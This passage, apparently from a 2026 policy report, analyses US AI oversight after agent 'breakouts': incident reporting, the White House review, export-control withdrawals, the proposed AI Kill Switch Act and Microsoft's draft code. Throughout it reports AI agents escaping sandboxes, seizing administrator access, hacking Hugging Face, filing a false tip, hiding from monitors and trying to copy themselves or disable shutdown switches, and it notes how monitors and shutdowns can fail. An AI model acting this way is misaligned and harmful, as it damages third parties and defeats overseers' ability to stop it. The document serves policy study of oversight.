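A reporting deadline would have made little difference in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the attack the day after realising that its agents were probably responsible. By then Hugging Face had already made the break-in public. Hugging Face also reported it to law enforcement, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). A rule could have helped only if it had covered the earlier events inside OpenAI, when agents first reached the internet in May or took over the package store in June. At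 that point nobody outside the company had been harmed, and California's law would hardly have applied.

The hijacked German website is a much better case for a reporting rule, because OpenAI officials knew about it for weeks and did not disclose it. If they had been required to report it promptly, other developers would have learned sooner that agents could turn a stranger's website into a message board. An evaluator with a right to report incidents could also have alerted them, but only if someone at OpenAI had told the evaluator or left a record that the evaluator could read.

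Nobody at Anthropic knew about the hacking incidents until the company searched for them, so a reporting rule would not have revealed them any sooner. An evaluator reading records at random would probably have missed them too. Suppose that six of the 141,006 test runs contained an attack on a real system, which is about what Anthropic's July account suggests. Someone who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had roughly a 4 percent chance of seeing one of the six. Automated searches improve the odds, but Anthropic's own first search missed the January incident. It would have been better to inspect the test set-up and check whether the machines were cut off from the internet. That takes an afternoon, and it would have revealed the fault and prevented most of the attacks.

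The false tip and the visa applications came from automated tests that ran before METR's team arrived in October. An evaluator might have asked why an agent with no general rule against submitting forms was inventing tasks on live websites. The agencies were unlikely to spot the problem because the tip looked like any other. Only Anthropic was likely to find out, which is a good reason to require it to look for such incidents.

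If Google's staff understood in May what their model had done, the White House's instruction would have brought the September disclosure forward by about four months, had the instruction existed then. California's 15-day limit would not have applied, because nobody was hurt.

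## Government review before release and the White House's voluntary approach

Pre-release review might keep a dangerous model off the market, whereas embedded evaluators and reporting rules only give outsiders information. A government agency tests the model before the developer offers it to customers and, if the law allows, can delay the release, attach conditions to it or block it. The United States has had such a review since the summer of 2026. It is officially voluntary, but in June the Trump administration made Anthropic withdraw two models and got OpenAI to restrict a launch.

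### How the federal review works

Federal testers were examining new models before Trump signed anything. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has had testing partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. In May it renegotiated them and added partnerships with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

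Pressure for stronger oversight had grown since April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", which would require a federal agency to approve each one before sale. According to Just Security, Trump planned to sign an order in May but pulled it hours before the ceremony, worried that it would slow American companies competing with China. He signed another version less than two weeks later, on 2 June, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

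The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a staged review. The agencies build a classified set of tests that measure how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying service, consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can then ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. If so, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days.

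After that, the model goes to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. These might be companies that run power grids or banks, which get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences before everyone else has it. Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. News reports often describe the 30 days instead as the last month before public release.

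The order specifies no consequence for a poor test result. Officials may share their assessment with the developer, but the section on testing gives them no power to delay or refuse a release. The section also states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The benchmark also measures only what a criminal or a foreign government could do with the model. It does not measure whether the model might attack someone on its own initiative, as happened in the breakouts. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, describes a wider shift under Trump from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to AI security, such as protection against cyberattacks.

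According to the same briefing, the review could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the problem. The order provides no new money, so it is unclear how the agencies will pay for some of the work. If federal systems hold sensitive details of every leading model, they become a more attractive target for spies.

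### What the White House has kept secret

The agencies finished their framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 4 August, officials went through it with representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft.

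People who knew about the talks disclosed some of the framework's contents. It probably sets rules for confidentiality and protecting the developers' intellectual property, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, reported that the framework covers only closed models. Two people who attended the meeting said Trump's advisers had told the companies that the government would not test open-weight models for now. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, shared the lead with the Treasury and Commerce secretaries.

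The exemption for open-weight models leaves a large gap. Nobody can recall such a model, so a review could prevent a dangerous one from spreading only if it happened before release.

CBS News reported on 10 September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that the framework was still unpublished. A month later, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the public did not know which models it covered, who had access to it or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute has tested American models.

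The government has a good reason to classify the tests. If developers knew the questions, they could train a model to do badly on them, and attackers would learn which weaknesses worried the government most. But that doesn't justify hiding who makes the decision, how long it takes or whether a company can appeal. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps drug makers' trade secrets confidential while publishing its rules for approval. Trump's order required secrecy only for the benchmark, so the administration chose to withhold the rest.

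A columnist at Semafor suggested a less sinister explanation, that "there isn't a ball to hide yet" because the government is still learning how to evaluate these models. This is plausible, since Gao reported that participants in the August meeting were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details. But if the method is unfinished, outside experts could help improve it, and they would need to see it to do so.

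Secrecy also affects competition, because smaller developers that officials did not invite could not prepare for a review whose rules they had never seen. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' concern that the government might be quietly deciding who got a head start. The choice of trusted partners also affects competition among customers. If a bank receives a powerful hacking model a month before its rivals, it can repair its systems first and may also find other uses for the model.

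### Two withdrawn models and a restricted launch

Before the framework existed, the government had already shown that it could restrict who used an AI model. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 for general use. Three days later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security ordered the company to deny all foreign nationals access to both models. The bureau cited a possible jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the concern apparently came from Amazon.

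Anthropic could not tell in real time which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The United States had restricted the chips used to train AI models, but according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, it had never applied export controls to a model itself.

On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a small set of approved organisations, according to Stratfor, a geopolitical intelligence firm. Both models returned on 1 July. Also on 26 June, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6, but only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman, who had planned to open the model to everyone, wrote on X that the limited release was "bad news" and that officials had asked for it. OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given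 OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

The legal basis for the order to Anthropic is doubtful. Export controls traditionally cover things that move from one country to another, but a customer abroad who uses Claude never receives the model. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* explains that the trained parameters stay on servers, typically in the United States, and only questions and answers cross the border. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an answer from a model as a release of the model's technology. If an answer is not a release, Commerce had no authority to restrict foreigners inside the United States.

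Commerce can reply that access to a model can allow someone to copy part of what it can do. A rival can send the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic itself has often accused Chinese companies of this. The argument is stronger for a customer sending millions of questions than for a foreign student in Boston who wants help with an essay, and the order covered both.

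The day after the withdrawal, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised that anyone in any country could download and run it. Z.ai must have built the model long before 12 June, so the American order did not cause the release. But the order gave Z.ai a strong argument with customers, because foreign companies that had built products on Fable 5 had just lost access to it overnight for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

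### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the United States now licenses frontier models without admitting it. He concedes that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps together did. The administration sets the standards, decides who gets early access and in effect chooses the release date. Conner does not think OpenAI agreed freely to limit GPT-5.6, because it did so two weeks after a competitor lost its best products. In Gao's article, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology similarly calls the arrangement "soft compliance", because a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk.

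The administration can point to the order's disclaimer, but it only prevents officials from using the section on testing as authority for a licensing requirement. Officials can still use other laws, such as those on exports, to the same effect. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company could not sue the government for violating the disclaimer.

OpenAI's case looks more like licensing than Anthropic's does. OpenAI showed officials its model and, at their request, delayed a broad launch until they approved, much as a licence would require. Commerce acted against Anthropic only after the launch, when the agencies had not yet designed the voluntary review, so Anthropic cannot have been punished for skipping it. Both cases date from June, so they are better evidence of what the government was willing to do in a hurry than of how it has used the finished framework since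 August.

In one respect the arrangement is worse for companies than an ordinary licence. A drug maker knows what it has to prove and can challenge a refusal, whereas Anthropic received what Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called a "standardless export letter". Transformer called the result the worst version of licensing, arbitrary and imposed after the fact. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that by late June some people in the industry were longing for the kind of regulation President Biden had favoured. Trump had repealed Biden's AI order in January 2025 on the grounds that it held back innovation.

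Discretion without published standards is also easy to abuse. Conner imagines officials secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or delaying one company's model while a competitor in which the president's family has invested goes ahead. There is no evidence that either has happened. But the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk", so without published criteria, outsiders could not tell whether the June order reflected danger, hostility or both. Conner allows that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

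### Trump's position after the breakouts

Trump kept the review voluntary after the breakouts. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that on 13 September, the day after Amodei published his essay on pacing, Trump blamed the new warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". The next day he said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong president.

That remark fairly summarises how the government behaved in June. A president who trusts his own judgement can force a model off the market and let it return a few weeks later, without a law that would also bind him. Such a guardrail depends on who is president and what that person hears about. It could not have worked in early July, when even the OpenAI managers responsible for incidents did not understand what the company's agents were doing.

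Trump's allies also doubted the developers' motives. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that companies worried about the speed of progress should slow themselves down without using Washington to hold back their competitors. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, agreed that the companies did not need Congress to slow down and proposed a meeting between Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the main developers.

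Trump and Johnson met the executives at the White House on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies promised internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended. They also promised to give their oversight staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. Outside auditors would assess the companies, and an independent committee of each company's board would review reports on the controls.

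Unlike the June order, this commitment addresses what went wrong at OpenAI, because it applies to models inside the company and covers their behavior as well as their hacking ability. Its weakness is enforcement, since the White House announced no penalty for breaking it, though Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch anyone who used AI for harm, but those agencies investigate people who misuse a model, and nobody at OpenAI had meant to attack anyone in July.

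The promises also rely on executives to act on what their staff tell them. On the day of the meeting, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored employees' warnings about security months before the attack on Hugging Face, while executives pushed for faster testing. OpenAI already had a board-level safety committee, and another committee with the same sources of information would probably not have learned about the agents' message boards any sooner.

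Even some signatories did not treat the commitment as sufficient. Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start", and Amodei said that ways of dealing with the risks were still under discussion. According to *The AI industry's contradictions take center stage in Washington, Silicon Valley* (Curi and Fried, 2026), the position of Trump and his allies that morning was that the industry should regulate itself if it is alarmed.

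Five days later Trump created an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. The task force answers to Trump and his chief of staff.

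The task force's stated job is to coordinate federal policy so that the United States keeps its lead in AI and the technology benefits all Americans. Members are supposed to consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. In his announcement, Trump mentioned leadership before protection. He gave the task force no new legal powers, which only Congress could grant.

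The task force could still be useful as a single point of contact, since three officials were sharing the work in August. Its best-known act so far is the October instruction on disclosing incidents, which its leaders issued soon after Trump praised self-policing. As in June, the administration disliked rules in general but gave firm orders when a particular case annoyed it.

### Proposals for binding review

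In June, Amodei had asked for a compulsory system. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify before an airline can fly passengers in them. Developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to submit them to a qualified outside tester, either a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

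The testers would look at four dangers:

- attacks on computer systems
- biological weapons
- loss of human control over AI
- automated research that could make the other three worse

The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas. The law would limit this power to the four dangers and include protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

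This is much broader than Trump's review, which covers only the first item, and it specifies what happens after a bad test result. One weakness, which Amodei acknowledges in general terms, is that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about a new technology. The standards would have to define an unacceptable risk of losing control, but there is no settled way to measure that risk. Hacking is easier to measure, because a tester can count how many machines a model breaks into.

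Compute is a convenient threshold because a regulator can check it before anyone tests the model. But a developer can make a model more dangerous through later training that uses relatively little compute, so regulators would need to revise a fixed threshold regularly.

Google has proposed something in between. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wants an independent body, supported by the industry and supervised by the federal government, to verify voluntary safety audits. This would make it harder for a company to exaggerate its safety record, but developers could still refuse to be audited.

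Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, has proposed a framework for constant oversight. It would let officials ask what a company's models were doing without waiting for the company to announce a product. It would also demand much more of officials, because they would have to keep monitoring models after each test ended, and the government would have to compete with AI companies for staff.

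Making review compulsory would require a new law. The Supreme Court expects Congress to give clear permission before an agency decides matters of great economic and political importance, and no statute clearly authorizes an agency to approve AI models. Courts might also treat a model's software or its answers as speech under the First Amendment. A licensing law would then need clear standards, quick decisions and a right to go to court, where the government would have to justify a refusal. Companies lacked most of these protections in June, so similar legislation could address both the constitutional problem and the complaint about arbitrary power.

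### Why release is the wrong moment

The main objection to pre-release review, in both Trump's version and Amodei's June proposal, is that it starts only when a company prepares to release a model. The breakouts happened while companies were testing models or using them internally, so such a review would have come too late or not at all.

The government reviewed GPT-5.6 before its broad launch. OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June, the same day agents in one of its hacking tests took control of its internal package store. Officials cleared the broad launch by 8 July, the day a new message board appeared inside OpenAI. Three days later, the agents broke into Hugging Face. A small share of them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest ran on a research model to which the 30-day window would never have applied.

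Officials considered what outsiders might do with the public version of GPT-5.6, which had filters. The July agents ran without those filters, so the review did not exactly fail. But the same model carried out an attack within a few days of its approval, which shows how little the approval covered.

Anthropic's cases fit the same pattern. Two involved unreleased or early versions of models. When the model was already public, as with the false homicide tip, a certificate for the model would not have covered the exercise Anthropic was using it for.

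Tests can cause breakouts, including tests run by governments. The British institute is the sort of public body that supporters of review have in mind, and it had breakouts of its own. The NSA's benchmark has to measure how well a model hacks, and an agency that does this with the model's filters off needs a better sandbox than the developers had in July. The NSA has long experience of isolating secret networks, which a private tester under Amodei's plan might lack.

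Supporters of release review can reply that release puts a model in the hands of millions of people, some of them criminals. Gaudette's account of the attempted attack on a Mexican water utility shows that this danger is real, so a review for misuse is worth having even if it does nothing about breakouts. A review could also cover a model's development. If reviewers had required OpenAI to hand over records of unexplained behaviour during the development of GPT-5.6, they might have seen the message board of May and asked about it before July. They would also have needed records of the research model, because it was involved in the trouble too.

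The comparisons with aircraft and drugs also support earlier review than Hassett or Amodei proposed. An experimental aircraft needs a special FAA certificate before a test flight. A company must submit its plans to the FDA before testing an unapproved drug on people, and the agency has 30 days to object. The government concluded long ago that approval before sale was not enough in either industry, because tests can hurt outsiders or volunteers.

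The same rule would be harder for AI developers to follow. A drug company starts a limited number of human trials, but a developer produces many versions of a model during training and may start using several the day they are ready. Waiting 30 days for each would nearly halt research. People who want a pause might welcome that, but reviewing every version would overload any agency with a few dozen qualified testers.

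Approving the place and the procedure would be more practical. American laboratories that want to handle anthrax have to register with the federal government and accept inspections, but inspectors do not examine every culture. A developer could similarly need approval for the computing environment where it runs agents without filters. The inspector would check that the sandbox has no route to the internet, that alarms reach someone with authority to stop the run, and that staff cannot restart it until they understand what set off the alarm. OpenAI would have failed the last check when it resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

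Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that the government can constrain development as well as deployment in ways that independent auditors can verify. The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI offer some evidence that outsiders can inspect work in progress. However, the redactions and restricted access also show how much a company will withhold when the law does not require it to cooperate.

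In June, Amodei wanted the government to block unsafe releases. The capability thresholds and waiting period he proposed in November would also cover training and internal use. Under those rules, a regulator would have had reason to examine OpenAI's research model before agents began running on it, whether or not the company planned to sell it.

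## Government power to shut models down

If inspectors and reviewers miss a dangerous model, the government needs a way to stop it. In June it used export controls, which were not designed for that purpose. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The bill would authorize the Department of Homeland Security to order a company to restrict a model or switch it off.

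### What the bill requires

The bill covers a company only if it meets three conditions. The company must operate an AI system whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power at American cloud prices. It must offer that system to others, for example as an online service. It must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. The bill can also cover a company that builds products on someone else's model.

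The revenue test could exempt the newest models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so it earned nothing from that model in 2025. If officials applied the test to each model separately, Astra would be exempt until at least January 2027, and by then OpenAI might have replaced it with a stronger model. Officials could instead add up the revenue from all of a company's large models. The decision would fall to the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which would write the detailed rules, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

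CISA would have 90 days after the bill became law to require each covered company to maintain the technical ability to:

- stop the model from producing output
- cut off users' access
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use
- shut the system down

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors' announcement, also lists throttling, or slowing a model down. The bill only directs officials to consider requiring throttling, along with milder steps such as disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

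The secretary of homeland security could issue an emergency order after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The secretary would first have to find that a "covered incident" had occurred outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose, in a controlled setting, to find its flaws. Any of these would count as an incident:

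- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only the item on deaths and damage requires anyone to have suffered harm, so a customer's coding agent changing a safety setting without permission might count as a loss of control. But the secretary can act only after an incident has happened. Tests showing that a model could help someone build a biological weapon would not be enough.

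A company would have 15 days after learning of an incident to report it. If it received an order, it would have to preserve the model's parameters and records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no date on which an order expires and no test for lifting one.

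The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an order. The smallest covered company earns about $1.4 million a day from its models, so it could not afford either fine for long. A company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year, or $20 million a day, might decide that defying an order was worth the fine. The department could then ask the attorney general to sue for compliance.

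### The case for a switch

*AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (Lieu, 2026) compares AI to factories and subways, which have emergency stops, and to food, toys and cars, which regulators can recall. Lieu also disputes the view that the government already has enough power. He says that when Anthropic's models were withdrawn in June, officials had no defined thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. He argues that procedures should be set before an emergency.

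That is a good argument for having a procedure, but Lieu's bill would not have supplied one in June. The government acted over a possible jailbreak. Nobody had died, and the model had not hidden anything or pursued a goal of its own, so there was no covered incident under the bill. The sponsors' announcement still presents the bill as an answer to that case. Lieu also describes the bill's response as "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". The bill requires a proportionate order, but it does not require the secretary to try a restriction first.

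A stronger reason for government power is that companies might not use a switch even if they have one. *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, as saying that "the incentives are just not aligned", even where a switch is trivial to build. A company that stops its model loses money and gives rivals time to catch up, neither of which would affect the secretary.

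Lieu cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring companies to keep a guaranteed ability to shut models down. Fewer people might support letting the homeland security secretary order a shutdown. Hall reports that Jack Clark of Anthropic suggested mandatory kill switches in September. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) reports that even Trump has said people will "always have something to stop them".

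In October Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue", as Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*. His support suggests the idea appeals to Republicans beyond Moran, but it is not an endorsement of this bill, which was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November.

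Two other House Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, previewed a broader plan in early October. Hashim and Irwin describe it as a new federal agency that would set standards, combined with an "emergency switch" for the government to shut models down. An agency of specialists could work out in advance what counts as losing control and how to switch off a model safely. Under Lieu's bill, CISA would have 90 days to do much of this on top of its other work. But Lieu's bill could take effect much sooner, because a new agency would need money, premises and staff whom AI companies also want to hire. The Beyer–Jacobs outline leaves open who would order a shutdown and how a company could appeal.

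Lieu has since moved some way towards broader legislation himself. On 1 December he said he would release a bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure by the end of the year. *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Lieu wants Congress to set broad principles and let agencies handle the details, because specific requirements may need revisiting as the technology changes. California lawmakers introduced a package of bills on 7 December that includes emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI, according to *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (KTVU, 2026).

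### What it takes to stop a model

A model is easiest to stop when it runs only on its developer's computers. "You literally unplug a cable," Vermeer says. A large model actually runs on many servers at once, but the developer controls all of them and can stop the model answering requests, as Anthropic did in June when it withdrew two models from every customer.

A developer has less control when it licenses a model for another company to run. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical security firm that adapts a licensed model and runs it on rented machines. The agent breaks into hospitals and utilities while sending the firm false logs. The original developer has no way to shut the agent down, and the firm sees no reason to.

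Stopping a model in internal use should be simpler because no outside customers depend on it, but staff have to know which of thousands of runs to end and have control of the machines. In June, OpenAI's agents took administrator control of the company's package store. If agents gained similar control of the software that starts and stops runs, they could block a shutdown or make a failed one look successful.

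Nobody can switch off an open-weight model that people have already copied. Lieu said in August that his bill, as written, does not cover such models, but that he might later include them in an alert system (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

One way to shut down the copies is to disable the chips they run on. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute. In 2024 the Center for New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that need an operating licence. Either system would work only on chips that had the feature, so countries would have to agree to build it into all the most advanced ones. A fault in the signal could also stop the chips of every honest user at once.

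An agent acting on other people's systems usually sends commands remotely while the model runs on its developer's machines. Stopping the model stops the agent but does not undo what it has done. Switching off Mythos 5, for example, would not have removed its malicious package from the systems that had run it. Stolen passwords also keep working until their owners change them. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that halts an agent and blocks its credentials, but operators can't block credentials they don't know the agent has.

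If an agent copied its own parameters to an outside machine, the developer's switch could no longer shut it down. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that researchers have caught models trying to copy themselves and to disable a switch. Vermeer thinks local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far, but calls a worldwide shutdown "an almost impossible thing to do".

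Colgan and colleagues found that neither federal nor state officials could cut a data centre's electricity both quickly and legally, though people often suppose the government could do this as a last resort. Backup power kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. The realistic route is a court order, which takes time. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. This criticism applies less to Lieu's bill, which requires technical preparation, but the bill's emergency orders go only to covered AI companies, not to data centre landlords or internet providers.

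### The July attack under the bill

The attack that prompted the bill might not have qualified as a covered incident, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), because OpenAI's agents were taking part in a structured test and most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI did not offer to anyone.

Government lawyers could contest both points. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents that have reached another company's servers are no longer in one. OpenAI would probably be a covered company because of the models it sells. Its duty to keep a switch would then apply to any "covered technology of such covered entity", which could include a research model. But OpenAI would still have a respectable case in court. Congress could prevent this dispute by stating that the testing exclusion ends when a model reaches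 a real outside system.

Even if the bill had been in force and had clearly applied, the secretary would have had nobody to send an order to, because Hugging Face detected the break-in but did not know whose agents were responsible. According to a Reuters account cited by Saunders in *The Model Hacked Its Own Exam*, the first clues emerged inside OpenAI on the weekend of 18 and 19 July. Hugging Face had cut the agents off on 13 July. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the stolen credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

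An order at that point would not have stopped any of the attack. It might have prevented further trouble inside OpenAI, where agents running on a different model had regained administrator access on 19 July. OpenAI later paused training for two weeks without an order.

The bill could have done more good in the spring. Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw some of the agents' activity as they used the package store to reach the internet. Those agents were in ordinary training, not a structured test, so the exclusion would probably not have applied. Getting around limits on internet access could also count as a loss of control. If the 15 days had started then, the department would have received a report by about 10 June, a month before the attack. The department could then have ordered OpenAI to suspend the runs until the company had closed the route. This assumes that the team understood what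 it saw.

The bill requires companies to be able to stop a model but not to monitor it. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that before July, OpenAI closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called closely tracking agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring".

OpenAI has since introduced its own procedure for pausing its agents. An AI monitor reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Scribner reports OpenAI's claim that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be true, but staff also received an alert on 27 June and concluded that the run could continue. They could make the same mistake under the new rule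 by wrongly dismissing an alarm within 30 minutes.

Monitors also miss attacks. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks designed to be hard to detect, running each one ten times. It missed half of them all ten times and reliably caught only eight. A company that misses an attack will not use its shutdown switch, and the government will not know to order a shutdown.

### Speed, misuse and dependence

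A government order would be too slow to stop an attack like July's, even if officials knew about it from the start. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes about 17,600 agent actions over roughly four and a half days, or about 160 an hour. If the secretary took six hours to consult two other officials and make a finding, agents working at that rate would take almost 1,000 more actions in the meantime. The July agents needed only 13 hours to gain administrator-level access at Hugging Face.

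Supporters can reply that the company's own switch is for the first few hours, and the government's order is for a company that refuses to use it. That division is sensible, but it also means that requiring companies to maintain a switch, together with good monitoring, would probably prevent more damage than the emergency power, which gets most of the attention.

Critics also fear that officials would misuse the power. In *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, Charles (2026) warned on the conservative site Townhall that the government could shut AI down "on a whim". That is an overstatement, because the secretary would have to make a finding and report to Congress, and could be challenged in court. But a finding of lost control requires no death, damage or minimum level of danger, and agents often disobey small instructions. A secretary who disliked a company could probably find an incident that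 qualified, and the company might lose its customers before the court ruled.

Lieu responds that the government already shuts models down, with worse safeguards. It gave Anthropic no published standard in June, whereas his bill provides a definition, a deadline for reconsideration and court review. That is a real improvement, but the bill would not stop an administration from using export controls again if it found the new procedure inconvenient.

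Foreign governments have a related worry, because many of their companies use American models but have no say in US policy. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on US technology, which would be harder to do if Congress passed a law with that name.

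The remaining objection is that shutting down a model would affect everyone who relies on it. A hospital that used a model to sort urgent cases could lose it in the middle of a shift because of something the same model had done for a bank. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026), by a group of lawyers and technologists, argues that a kill switch would create new dangers for critical infrastructure without solving the problem its supporters fear. It favors rigorous testing, secure design and resilience instead.

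The bill requires CISA to consider this risk, and the possibility of moving users to a backup, when it writes its rules. But an emergency order only has to be proportionate to the incident. The secretary would not have to weigh the shutdown's effect on hospitals, and neither the developer nor the hospital would have to keep a backup ready. Lieu compares the bill to crash testing for cars, but a recall seldom disables every car of a model at once. A requirement to keep an older model available for essential users would answer much of the objection, unless the older model had the same fault.

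### Microsoft's draft code

A shutdown switch is more dependable if the model does not resist it. In September Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. In October Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task.

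Lieu's bill and Microsoft's code share an aim, but the bill would require a company to keep control of its servers, whatever its model was inclined to do. The code is supposed to shape those inclinations, which would still matter if an agent gained control of the servers or ran somewhere its developer could not reach.

Accepting shutdown would not have helped at OpenAI in July, because nobody tried to shut the agents down until it was too late. The rule about failing a task is more relevant, because many of the agents had identified their tasks as impossible. If they had reported this and stopped, they would have had no reason to attack Hugging Face.

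Writing such a rule is much easier than training a model to follow it under pressure, when the model may justify actions it first judged wrong, as Mythos 5 did. Microsoft had not used its draft in training at the time of publication, and it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

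## Making developers pay for damage

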